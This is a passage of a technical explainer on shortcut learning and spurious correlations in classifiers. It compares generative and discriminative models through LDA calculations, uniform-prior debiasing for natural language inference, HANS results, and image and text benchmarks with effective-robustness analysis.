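
The smallest solution mixes these strategies. Let a and b be the weights on the core feature and the shortcut, and treat the core feature as exactly equal to the label. Whatever margin these two leave missing has to come from the noise, so the total squared size is approximately

a² + b² + (32/369) [0.9(1 − a − b)² + 0.1(1 − a + b)²]

It is smallest at a = 0.076 and b = 0.059. The shortcut's weight is then 78% of the core feature's, compared with 5% for LDA with unlimited data and 2.5% for the exact posterior. The memorised noise only adds random error on new examples, and this classifier would be right on about 81% of those in the majority group and 54% in the minority group. It still uses the core feature somewhat, but with so few examples it does not distinguish a feature that is always right from one that is right 90% of the time.

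In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proved that, on a similar dataset with a noisier core feature, a classifier relies on the shortcut when the minority is small enough. As in Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis, this is because a classifier that uses the shortcut needs extra weights only for the exceptions. Here those weights memorise noise. A classifier that used only the core feature would have to memorise every example where noise has pushed that feature too far towards the wrong side, and these make up a constant fraction of the dataset.

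Sagawa and colleagues also simulated the effect with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, and gave the minority extra weight in training. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to memorise its training data. Much larger models levelled off at around 55%, although their average error was lower. When they replaced the shortcut with pure noise, the larger models did better on the worst group too.

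### What the simulations found

Li and colleagues trained LDA and logistic regression on between 16 and 4,096 examples with 1,026 features, averaging results over 25 random seeds. At s = 0.15 the two had similar in-distribution accuracy, but logistic regression matched LDA only because it used the shortcut. LDA was much more accurate on the minority group and had essentially no gap between majority and minority accuracy, while logistic regression had a large one. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight relative to the core feature with as few as 16 examples. Logistic regression gave the shortcut substantial weight until it was trained on thousands of examples, and it also put more weight on the noise features than LDA did.

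Repeating the experiment with s raised to 0.6 reversed the order. LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both in-distribution and on the minority group. The unlimited-data calculation predicts this for large training sets, where the shortcut weight approaches 2.20 in logistic regression and 4.44 in LDA. It cannot explain the result for 16 or 64 examples, where errors in estimating the weights matter more.

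Next, they fixed the number of training examples at 32 and the number of features at 1,024, and varied the shortcut's size B and the variance of the noise features. They plotted which classifier did better at each combination and called the result a generalisation phase diagram, by analogy with the diagrams that show at what temperature and pressure a substance melts or boils. Each diagram uses a different value of s. They found three main regions:

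| Region | Better in-distribution | Better out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise variance | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Moderate noise, fairly strong shortcut | Logistic regression | LDA |
| High noise variance | LDA | LDA |

The fourth combination, with LDA better in-distribution and logistic regression better out-of-distribution, was extremely rare. As s increased, LDA used the shortcut and the noise features more.

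The amount of weight needed to memorise the training examples explains much of this pattern. Li and colleagues also compared noise variances of 0.01 and 1.00, and the max-margin classifier overfitted more easily at 1.00. With 1,024 noise features, memorising 32 examples takes a squared weight of about 3.1 at a variance of 0.01, which is more than using the core feature requires, but only 0.03 at a variance of 1.00.

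The size of the shortcut, B, affects the max-margin classifier for a similar reason, since a larger B gives the same margin with a smaller weight. If we repeat the 32-example calculation with B = 3, the shortcut contributes 5.6 times as much to the score as the core feature, and minority-group accuracy drops to about 2%. For LDA with unlimited data, B makes no difference. Tripling the shortcut triples the difference between its class means but multiplies its variance by nine, so its weight falls to a third and its contribution stays at 4.44. Li and colleagues therefore expect generative classifiers to do comparatively better as shortcuts or noise get stronger, although they stress that neither kind is always better.

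### Whether the advantage comes from modelling the input

LDA is an unusual generative classifier because its weights can also be found discriminatively. Mai and Liao show that they are proportional to the weights from fitting the labels +1 and −1 by least squares, so the two methods draw the same boundary when the classes are balanced. The simulations can therefore be seen as comparing two losses on the label, the squared loss and the logistic loss, rather than comparing modelling the input with modelling the label. The squared loss increases again when the margin exceeds 1, much like Puli and colleagues' losses.

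The formula for LDA requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, but a matrix estimated from 32 examples with 1,024 features has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant λ to the matrix's diagonal, which corresponds to ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large weights. As λ approaches zero, ridge regression approaches the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of exactly 1. In the 32-example calculation above, the max-margin classifier also gives every example a margin of exactly 1, so the two methods would produce the same classifier, with a shortcut weight of 78% of the core weight. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) covers this phenomenon in general, using "support vector machine" as another name for a max-margin classifier.

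Li and colleagues do not specify which repair they used. It was presumably a different one, since their LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with only 16 examples. For instance, first dividing each feature by its standard deviation within a class would favour the core feature, because the difference between the class means would then be 2/0.15 = 13.3 for the core feature and 1.6/0.6 = 2.7 for the shortcut. Some of LDA's advantage on small datasets may therefore come from the repair. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, derive how much of a spurious correlation ridge regression learns, which depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the covariance of the data.

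Discriminative classifiers can also be robust to noise features. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) proves that when discriminative classifiers are trained with a penalty on their scores, their best achievable accuracy does not depend on the amplitude of noise unrelated to the class difference. Li and colleagues' logistic regression had no such penalty. Adding one might shrink the region where LDA outperforms it because of high noise, though the proof does not cover shortcuts.

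### A comparison with neural networks

Kasa and colleagues (2026) also criticise the choice of LDA because it computes its weights directly from a formula suited to normally distributed data, while logistic regression finds its weights step by step. They therefore compared two neural networks trained by gradient descent on similar data, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440. The generative network, a MADE (masked autoencoder for distribution estimation), predicts each feature from the label and the features before it.

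The result was the opposite of Li and colleagues' main finding. The discriminative network had better overall and worst-group accuracy at every training set size tested, and more data did not fully eliminate the generative network's reliance on the shortcut. In a repeat of the comparison with small Transformers, the discriminative model again had higher worst-group accuracy.

The data may explain part of the disagreement. Kasa and colleagues use 2 noise features in their main configuration and 64 in their largest, compared with Li and colleagues' 1,024. Fewer noise features leave much less noise to memorise, and in the phase diagrams logistic regression does better where noise is weak. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because when noise features were added, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance while the discriminative network's fell only slightly.

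The generative network's model of the shortcut probably contributed too. In these data, the shortcut clusters around two values within each class, but the MADE predicts each feature with a single normal distribution. The same mismatch doubles the shortcut's weight in LDA, and more data would not remove it. It also weakens the objection that LDA's assumptions match the data, since they fit the core and noise features but not the shortcut. A language model does not have this limitation, because it gives each possible token its own probability and can represent a two-valued feature exactly.

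The collapse with added noise points to a second problem. The noise features have the same distribution in both classes, so an exact generative model would give them no weight. The MADE must have learned slightly different distributions for the two classes, and these errors add up over the features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that generative training by itself does not protect against shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it generally increases reliance on them.

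Kasa and colleagues explain their result by saying that a generative classifier has to model the shortcut as part of the input, whereas a discriminative one can ignore features it doesn't need for the decision. This explanation holds when the core feature is sufficient to predict the label. When the core feature is noisy, the shortcut carries extra information about the training labels, and a discriminative classifier that ignored it would have a higher training loss.

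### Features that agree with the label most consistently

Li and colleagues interpret their simulations as evidence that generative classifiers give more weight to consistently predictive features, and they define core features as consistently predictive. LDA does this by dividing by the variance. A core feature that stays close to +1 in one class and −1 in the other has a small variance and gets a large weight. A shortcut usually matches the class, but the exceptions lie far from the rest of the class and increase the shortcut's variance, which lowers its weight. More generally, a generative classifier gives less weight to a feature if it makes the correct class's examples improbable under the learned model.

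LDA's measure of consistency is not simply how often a feature is right, however. At s = 0.6 the core feature has the correct sign in 95% of examples and the shortcut in 90%, yet LDA gives the shortcut enough weight to misclassify more than a third of the minority. The problem gets worse as the shortcut becomes more reliable. If the shortcut is right with probability ρ, it contributes

(2ρ − 1) / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

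to the LDA score, compared with ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) in the exact log-odds. At ρ = 0.6 the two are nearly equal, at 0.42 and 0.41. At ρ = 0.99 they are 49.5 and 4.6. Suppose that s is 0.3, so that the core feature has the wrong sign in only 0.04% of examples. With a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, LDA would misclassify practically every minority example, while the exact posterior would misclassify about 0.4% of them. A generative classifier can therefore follow the less consistent feature if it models that feature's distribution badly.

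Modelling the shortcut well doesn't help either if the shortcut really is more consistent than the core feature. This could happen if almost all X-rays of pneumonia patients in a dataset came from one hospital and carried its stamp, while the visible signs of the disease were often ambiguous. In the table above, at s = 1, the core feature is right 84% of the time and the shortcut 90%, and even the exact posterior gets more than half of the minority examples wrong.

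Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers a more extreme case, in which s is at least 1 and the shortcut is right in at least 99.95% of training examples. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. An exact generative classifier would do no better. At s = 1, it would misclassify more than 99% of minority examples, because the shortcut adds about 7.6 to the exact log-odds while a typical core feature adds 2.

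A classifier with no noise features to memorise can keep its worst-group error below 25% in a case of this kind if each group gets equal total weight during training. This reweighting removes the correlation between shortcut and label from the objective, but it does not change the max-margin classifier. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size did help large models in practice. On the CelebA hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data and got a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large models trained on all the data with reweighting. Both methods require knowing which training examples belong to the minority.

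## Removing a known dataset bias by changing the label prior

The method of Asael and colleagues does not require this knowledge, but it does require knowing which part of the input, B, contains the bias. They train a generative model, p(R|y,B), of the rest of the input, R, given the label y and B. At test time they give every label the same prior probability, whatever B is. In natural language inference, B is the hypothesis and R is the premise.

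### Scoring only the premise

Gururangan and colleagues give an SNLI example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The word "not" suggests contradiction before one has read the premise. A generative classifier that models the whole pair multiplies two factors, where P is the premise and H the hypothesis:

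p(P, H|y) = p(H|y) p(P|y, H)

The hypothesis-only bias is in the factor p(H|y), because hypotheses with "not" are more common among contradictions. Treating the labels as equally common, as Li and colleagues' text classifier does, leaves that factor in place. Asael and colleagues drop it. Their model reads the hypothesis with a label token in front and predicts the premise token by token. The classifier then picks the label under which the premise is most probable:

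ŷ = argmax p(P|y, H)

By Bayes' rule, this is the most probable label when p(y|H) is uniform. The classifier can still use the conflict between "selling" and "not taking money", because it scores the premise given the hypothesis. It loses only the evidence that the hypothesis provides on its own.

Most of the experiments use BART, which has an encoder to read text and a decoder to generate it, so it fits the task directly. BERT has only an encoder, so Asael and colleagues combined it with a second BERT they modified to generate text from left to right.

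### The proof

Asael and colleagues call the result a "provably unbiased model". To measure what the classifier can predict from B alone, they average its output over all possible remainders:

p(y|B) = Σ p(y|R, B) p(R|B)

where the sum runs over R. In a discriminative classifier this average can take any value. In a generative one, write π(y|B) for the prior that the user has chosen. Bayes' rule turns each term into p(R|y,B) π(y|B), and the prior comes out of the sum:

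p(y|B) = π(y|B) Σ p(R|y, B) = π(y|B)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible remainders add up to 1. If the prior is uniform, the average is uniform too.

The proof holds only if p(R|B) is computed from the model as the sum of p(R|y,B) π(y|B) over the labels. With a uniform prior, this describes a hypothetical dataset in which every hypothesis occurs equally often with each label and the model generates the premises, which are distributed differently from real ones.

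Suppose there are two labels and 90% of the real examples with a certain hypothesis are contradictions. The hypothesis occurs with only two premises, r₁ and r₂, and the model has learned their probabilities exactly.

| | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood if entailment | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood if contradiction | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Classifier's probability of entailment | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Frequency under the model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
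| Frequency in the real data | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The average probability of entailment is 0.5 under the model's own distribution, as the proof requires. On the real data it is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2, or about 0.36. A classifier should not be expected to average 0.5 on biased data like this, since only 10% of the real examples are entailments and a perfect classifier would average 0.1.

A more serious limitation is that the proof holds for any p(R|y,B), including a badly learned one. Suppose the training data contains few entailments with this hypothesis, and the model assigns most of its probability under "entailment" to a premise r₃ that nobody would write.

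| Premise | Likelihood if entailment | Likelihood if contradiction | Classifier's probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
| r₂ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12.5% |
| r₃ (never occurs) | 0.7 | 0 | 100% |

Under the model's own distribution, the three premises have frequencies of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, and the average is again exactly 50%. But r₃ never appears in real data, so the classifier labels every real example with this hypothesis as a contradiction, just as a model that relied on the hypothesis alone would. The risk is greatest where the bias is strongest, because the model has the fewest examples of the rarer labels to learn from.

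### What a guarantee for real data requires

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, prove a guarantee that does apply to real test data, under stronger assumptions. They consider a family of datasets that differ only in how a nuisance z, such as the background of a photograph, relates to the label:

p_D(x, y, z) = p(y) p_D(z|y) p(x|y, z)

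Within a family of datasets, cows may appear on grass more often in some than in others, but a cow on snow looks the same in all of them. An ordinary classifier that has learned the training distribution exactly can do worse on another dataset in the family than a classifier that ignores the input. Puli and colleagues instead predict the label as if it were independent of the nuisance, which here is the background. They prove that if knowing the nuisance would not improve this prediction further, the prediction is at least as good as ignoring the input on every dataset in the family, measured by the log-probability of the correct label.

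If z is the hypothesis, this condition always holds, because the classifier already takes the hypothesis as input. The guarantee therefore applies to the uniform-prior classifier if the labels are balanced, p(P|y,H) is the same in training and testing, and the model has learned this distribution exactly.

The hard test set satisfies the requirement that p(P|y,H) stay the same. Whether an example belongs to the set depends only on its label and hypothesis, so selecting the hard examples does not change the distribution of premises for a given label and hypothesis. A dataset written by other people may well violate the requirement, because the same hypothesis and label could go with different premises.

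### Choosing the biased part and its prior

The guarantee covers only the chosen B. When B is the hypothesis, the classifier can still exploit word overlap, for instance by giving "entailment" a higher score when the premise repeats words from the hypothesis. In comment moderation, one could put the identity words in B, but words that tend to accompany them would stay in R and could carry the same bias.

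A uniform prior is not always appropriate either. Almost any caption of a photograph with people in it entails "There is a person", so this hypothesis is real evidence about the label. The method of Asael and colleagues accepts any prior, but the user has to know which one to choose.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains why a uniform label distribution is an imperfect definition of "unbiased". In restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive rating, so neither word has a uniform label distribution. But only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Conversely, if negated and plain sentences are equally common under both ratings, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the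 sentiment by itself, although changing either one reverses it.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the label partly depends on most so-called spurious features in language tasks. For example, adding "not" to a hypothesis usually changes the correct answer, so a classifier that ignored "not" would make many mistakes. The uniform-prior method avoids this problem because the likelihood of the premise still depends on every word of the hypothesis.

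### Discriminative versions of the same correction

In principle, the correction does not need a generative model. Bayes' rule gives

p(y|P, H) / p(y|H) = p(P|y, H) / p(P|H)

and p(P|H) is the same for every label. Dividing a discriminative classifier's probabilities by those of a bias-only model therefore leads to the same decision as the uniform-prior generative classifier, if all the models are exact. In the two-premise example, an exact discriminative classifier gives r₁ a 31% probability of entailment. Dividing by the priors of 0.1 and 0.9 and rescaling gives 80%, as before.

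Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, built a training objective on this identity two years before Asael and colleagues' work. They wanted to maximise log p(P|y,H), but considered it too difficult to model the space of all sentences. They treated p(P|H) as a constant and maximised the difference between two discriminative terms:

log p(y|P, H) − α log p(y|H)

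Here α controls how strongly the objective penalises a bias. A hypothesis-only classifier learns to predict the label from the main model's representation of the hypothesis, while the main model learns to make that prediction fail.

Belinkov and colleagues trained this model on SNLI and tested it on twelve other test sets. It beat an ordinary discriminative classifier on nine of them, by less than two points in all but one case. They chose the settings separately for each test set, using labelled examples from the same dataset, so gains this small may partly reflect tuning. On the SNLI hard set, the model was 1.75 points worse than the ordinary classifier. A variant that paired hypotheses with random premises had some much larger gains, but it beat the ordinary classifier on only five test sets and lost an average of 11 points on SNLI.

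Product-of-experts training also uses the identity. It multiplies the main classifier's probabilities by those of a bias-only model during training and drops the bias-only model at test time. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies this approach with a hypothesis-only model built on ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

A third option, which Puli and colleagues also use, is to weight each training example by p(y)/p(y|B). In the two-premise example, entailments would get a weight of 5 and contradictions a weight of 0.56, so the two labels would count equally for that hypothesis. But according to the results of Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting may have little effect on a large network that fits every training example. A generative classifier avoids this problem because the user changes its prior after training. Dividing by a bias-only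 model's output also happens after training, but it needs accurate probabilities, and a network that has fitted all its training data is often overconfident.

### Synthetic label tokens

Asael and colleagues first tested the method on a bias they had added themselves. They put one of three tokens at the start of every MNLI hypothesis. With probability p the token matched the correct label, and otherwise they drew it at random from the three. At p = 0.9, the highest value tested, the token matched the label in about 93% of examples. They trained discriminative and generative BERT models on these data and tested them on hard examples without the synthetic bias.

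The discriminative model's accuracy fell steadily as p increased, while the generative model's stayed about the same. At high levels of bias, the generative model was more accurate. This is the method's clearest success on test data, although generative BERT started from a fairly low accuracy of 54.7% on the MNLI hard test set without any added tokens.

The synthetic token is also an ideal case because it depends only on the label and on chance. Once the label is known, the token carries no information about the premise, so an exact p(P|y,H) would not depend on it. A natural clue such as "not" changes the meaning of the hypothesis and so affects which premises fit it. The model has to learn this effect on meaning from data in which "not" occurs mostly with one label.

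### Results on natural biases

The table gives Asael and colleagues' results with BART. The first two groups concern hypothesis-only bias, and the third concerns word overlap. The last column gives their second measure of bias, the correlation with a bias-only model.

| Data and classifier | Ordinary test set | Hard test set | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SNLI, hypothesis** | | | | |
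| Bias-only | 70.4% | 31.6% | 38.8 | |
| Discriminative | 90.8% | 81.0% | 9.7 | 0.271 |
| Generative, uniform prior | 70.8% | 73.2% | −2.4 | −0.025 |
| **MNLI, hypothesis** | | | | |
| Bias-only | 57.9% | 37.8% | 20.1 | |
| Discriminative | 85.7% | 78.8% | 6.8 | 0.223 |
| Generative, uniform prior | 64.2% | 64.1% | 0.1 | −0.009 |
| **MNLI, overlap** | | | | |
| Bias-only | 56.3% | 9.4% | 47.0 | |
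| Discriminative | 86.4% | 79.7% | 6.7 | 0.171 |
| Generative, uniform prior | 63.7% | 65.6% | −1.9 | −0.043 |

By both measures, the generative classifier shows almost no sign of the bias because of the prior it uses. When Asael and colleagues used a learned hypothesis-only prior instead, the same SNLI model had a gap of 17.1 points, so training a model to predict the premise does not remove the bias if the prior reintroduces it.

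However, the generative classifier was much less accurate than the discriminative one, including on the hard sets. On the ordinary SNLI test set, it was barely more accurate than a model that never sees the premise. Asael and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of predicting a whole premise when only a few of its words affect the label. Discriminative fine-tuning recovered much of the lost accuracy but restored some of the bias.

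The discriminative classifier is more accurate on both the easy and hard parts of the SNLI test set, so it would be more accurate on any mixture of the two. About a third of the test set is hard, which implies an accuracy on the easy part of about 96% for the discriminative classifier and 70% for the generative one. The discriminative classifier was also more accurate with a larger model, the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, another pretrained language model. It got 85.0% of the hard SNLI examples right, compared with 78.5% for the generative classifier.

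Discriminative classifiers with some protection against bias are even stronger competitors. Among the earlier results that Asael and colleagues list, the best hard-set accuracies are 83.0% on SNLI, with a gap of 6.6 points, and 79.8% on MNLI, with a gap of 3.0 points. The uniform-prior classifier would be preferable only where removing the bias matters more than getting individual answers right.

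### Word overlap and the HANS test

In MNLI, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise is more likely to be an entailment. To remove this bias, Asael and colleagues defined B as the words that occur in both sentences and replaced each remaining word with a mask symbol. For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", little more than "woman" and "an umbrella" stays visible. The model reads a label token and this masked text, and predicts the full sentences.

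The masks also reveal the length of both sentences, so B contains more than the overlap. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer, which may have helped the bias-only model reach 56.3%. We can learn little from its very low accuracy on the hard set, because Asael and colleagues built that set from the errors of the same kind of model.

They also used HANS, a test set that Tom McCoy and colleagues published in 2019 to expose reliance on overlap. All its examples have high overlap, but only half are entailments, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In its three parts, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, repeats a continuous stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit from it.

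| Classifier | Any order | Continuous stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 80.7% | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Product of experts | 72.9% | 65.3% | 69.6% |
| Generative, uniform prior | 50.7% | 57.7% | 53.2% |

The generative classifier was close to chance on HANS, the test designed for the bias it was supposed to avoid. Asael and colleagues suggest that the masked input was too unfamiliar. Their training sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens, of which one or two overlap and the rest are masked. In HANS all but one or two tokens overlap, so the input contains almost no masks.

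The choice of B offers another explanation. Suppose the premise is "The lawyer thanked the judge" and the hypothesis is "The judge thanked the lawyer". Every word occurs in both sentences, so nothing is masked, and B is the whole input. B is then enough to determine the label, which contradicts the definition of a structural bias. With nothing left to predict, the likelihoods hardly differ between labels, so with a uniform prior the classifier is guessing. Many HANS examples are close to this case, so more familiar training data might not solve the problem.

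### What the gap and the correlation measure

Both the gap and the correlation with a bias-only model are about zero for a random guesser. The random guesser in Asael and colleagues' comparison had correlations between −0.018 and 0.007, about as close to zero as the generative classifier's. Neither measure can distinguish a classifier that has learned the task without the bias from one that has learned very little. This distinction matters on HANS, but on SNLI and MNLI the generative classifier's accuracy was well above chance, so it had learned something.

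An accuracy gap between the ordinary and hard test sets can also exist without any bias. For a given label and hypothesis, an exact uniform-prior classifier is equally accurate on both sets, but the sets contain different mixtures of labels and hypotheses. If the combinations in the hard set are easier to judge from the premise, the gap is negative and could cancel out the gap caused by a real bias.

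The SNLI hard set may favour another shortcut, word overlap, but the evidence is weak. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) tested a baseline that ranks the hypotheses for a premise by their word overlap with it. The baseline was right on 39.1% of the easy examples and 44.6% of the hard ones. With fewer than 300 examples in each group, sampling error could explain the difference. If the difference is real, a classifier that relied on overlap would tend to have a negative gap, like the generative classifier's on SNLI.

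The correlation has a different problem, which is that a low value can be a sign of low accuracy. Asael and colleagues define it as the correlation between the classifier's predictions and those of a bias-only model, but on biased data even a perfect classifier agrees with the bias-only model most of the time. On SNLI the bias-only model is right 70.4% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, its predictions have a correlation of about 0.56 with a perfect classifier's.

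The discriminative classifier's value of 0.271 on SNLI is too low to be a correlation between predicted labels, given that it was right on more than 90% of the examples. The figures fit better if the calculation compares whether the two models are right on the same examples. In that case the correlation follows from the gap Δ, the classifier's accuracy a and the share h of hard examples:

ρ = Δ √(h/(1 − h)) / √(a(1 − a))

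For the discriminative classifier in the overlap experiment, a is 0.864, h is about 0.437 and Δ is 0.067. The formula gives a correlation of 0.173, and the reported value is 0.171. The correlation would then be the gap on another scale rather than independent evidence. The synthetic experiment is more informative because Asael and colleagues measured the correlation on examples with random tokens, where a perfect classifier would have no correlation with the tokens.

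Ignatev and colleagues measured reliance on the hypothesis more directly by replacing every premise with "Something is happening" and checking how often a classifier still gave the original label. RoBERTa, a discriminative model fine-tuned for natural language inference, did so for 51.4% of the easy examples and 28.1% of the hard ones. This 23.3-point gap is larger than the 15.8-point gap with the real premises, which suggests that an informative premise can hide some of the reliance on the hypothesis. The test would be harder to interpret for Asael and colleagues' classifier, which would have to compare the probabilities of a premise unlike most of those in its training data.

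## Tests on image and text benchmarks

An object and its background in a photograph share one grid of pixels, so the input usually has no separate part to treat as B. Li and colleagues model the whole image without specifying the shortcut. Their results on four image benchmarks and CivilComments are the main evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Kasa and colleagues (2026) tested the same claim on text and found the opposite.

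### Classifying with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image x with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as the noise level t rises. A neural network has to predict the noise from the noisy image and the label. It does this better if it has learned what images with that label look like.

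To classify a test image, one adds noise to it and lets the network predict that noise once under each candidate label. After many repetitions, the label with the lowest average squared error wins. The error stands in for the class-conditional likelihood:

log p(x|y) ≈ −E‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖² + constant

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and E the average over noise and noise levels. Li and colleagues' printed formula lacks the minus sign, so taken literally it would favour the label that fits worst. The procedure they describe correctly picks the lowest error.

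An invented example with three draws of noise:

| Draw | Error under "landbird" | Error under "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| Average | 0.127 | 0.123 |

The errors differ much more between noise draws than between labels, so if each label had its own draws, chance would often decide the result. Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) therefore use the same noise for every label in *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*. They also found that counting the draws in which each label has the lowest error, here two to one for "waterbird", works better than averaging the errors.

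The average error only roughly approximates the likelihood. The exact bound on log p(x|y) weights the noise levels differently from the usual training loss, so the average error is not on the scale of a log-probability, and one cannot simply add log p(y) to it. Picking the label with the lowest error treats all labels as equally common.

The method comes from Diffusion Classifier, which Alexander Li and other colleagues published in 2023. It is slow, requiring 200 passes through the network per image on most of Li and colleagues' image benchmarks (100 draws for each of the two labels). Favero and colleagues needed 3.72 seconds on a data-centre GPU to classify one image with 501 draws.

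### Five benchmarks and four discriminative baselines

The image benchmarks include Waterbirds, where the worst groups are birds on backgrounds unusual for their type, and the CelebA hair-colour task, where the worst group is blond men. Camelyon17 consists of tissue slides that may contain a tumour. Its training slides come from three hospitals and its test slides from a fourth, which may stain and prepare samples differently. In FMoW, the classifier predicts what a building or piece of land in a satellite image is used for. The test images come from a later period than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier does worst.

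Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch. They chose settings and stopping points by accuracy on in-distribution validation data, with the classes weighted equally, because one rarely knows how the data will change. The discriminative image models were ResNets, which are standard image networks, in three sizes. For each size, they tried four learning rates and four penalties on large weights. They used default settings for the diffusion models. For CivilComments, they compared a Transformer encoder with an autoregressive language model.

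Li and colleagues included three alternatives to ordinary discriminative training. Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and uses it to find the examples a second network should concentrate on. Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. The third samples the classes equally often. Li and colleagues label it "RWY/DFR", where DFR is Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining. DFR normally relies on a small dataset without the spurious correlation, but without group labels to construct one, only the class balancing remains.

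Each cell in the table gives in-distribution accuracy followed by accuracy on the worst group or the shifted test set, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Class-balanced | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 86.4 / 28.9 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
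| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 87.9 / 49.4 | 89.2 / 55.6 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier has the best second number on all five benchmarks, but its lead over the best baseline ranges from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to 0.5 points on CelebA. It is also the most accurate in-distribution on Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and FMoW, so it has no accuracy cost on these datasets.

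The CelebA result is weak evidence about the effect of modelling the input. Class balancing alone raised the discriminative classifier's worst-group accuracy by 18.4 points, almost as much as switching to a generative classifier did, and left it 2.9 points more accurate in-distribution. Blond people are a minority in CelebA, so a rule that ignores the label prior predicts "blond" more often, which helps with blond men even if the model has learned nothing more about hair. Class balancing also closed more than half of the gap on CivilComments.

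The two methods designed to counter shortcuts were weak baselines. Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training on four of the five benchmarks, and Just Train Twice did worse on two. Both have extra settings to tune, and tuning them for in-distribution accuracy does not favor values that reduce reliance on the shortcut.

### Effective robustness

A classifier that is better overall will usually also do better on shifted data. To separate the two effects, Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced the term "effective robustness" in 2020. They plotted the in-distribution accuracy of many models against their out-of-distribution accuracy and fitted a trend. If β(a) is the out-of-distribution accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy a, then

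effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

If ordinary models with 90% in-distribution accuracy typically reach 50% on shifted data, a model with the same in-distribution accuracy that reaches 60% on shifted data has an effective robustness of 10 percentage points.

According to Li and colleagues, Diffusion Classifier was the first to show nontrivial effective robustness on ImageNet-A without additional training data. ImageNet-A is a set of natural photographs that ordinary classifiers often get wrong. In their own tests, the generative classifiers were clearly above the discriminative trend on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they were on the same trend line as the discriminative models, but further along it. So the largest gain in the table, on Waterbirds, does not show effective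 robustness. A discriminative classifier with the same in-distribution accuracy might do equally well on the worst group, though none of those tested came close.

Li and colleagues also tested two benchmarks in which the test images show different subtypes of each class from the training images. The generative classifier was slightly above the trend on Living-17, which has 17 classes of animals, and much further above it on Entity-30, which has 30 broader classes. The discriminative results came from the paper that introduced the benchmarks and included models with stronger augmentation or adversarial training.

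A model can, however, be above the line without having learned different features. If we lower the probability at which an ordinary toxicity classifier labels a comment toxic, its accuracy on toxic comments rises, and its average accuracy falls because most comments are non-toxic. If the worst group is a toxic one, the classifier moves above the line even though its features haven't changed. CelebA and CivilComments, the two benchmarks with the clearest effective robustness, are also the two where we would expect leaving out the prior to have this effect. Living-17 and Entity-30 are less open to this objection, because their shift is in the kinds of animals or objects, not in how often each label occurs.

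Each discriminative point on the plots is a separate training run, whereas the diffusion points are successive checkpoints of one run, so the generative trend for each image dataset comes from a single model.

### Model size, image encoder and pretraining

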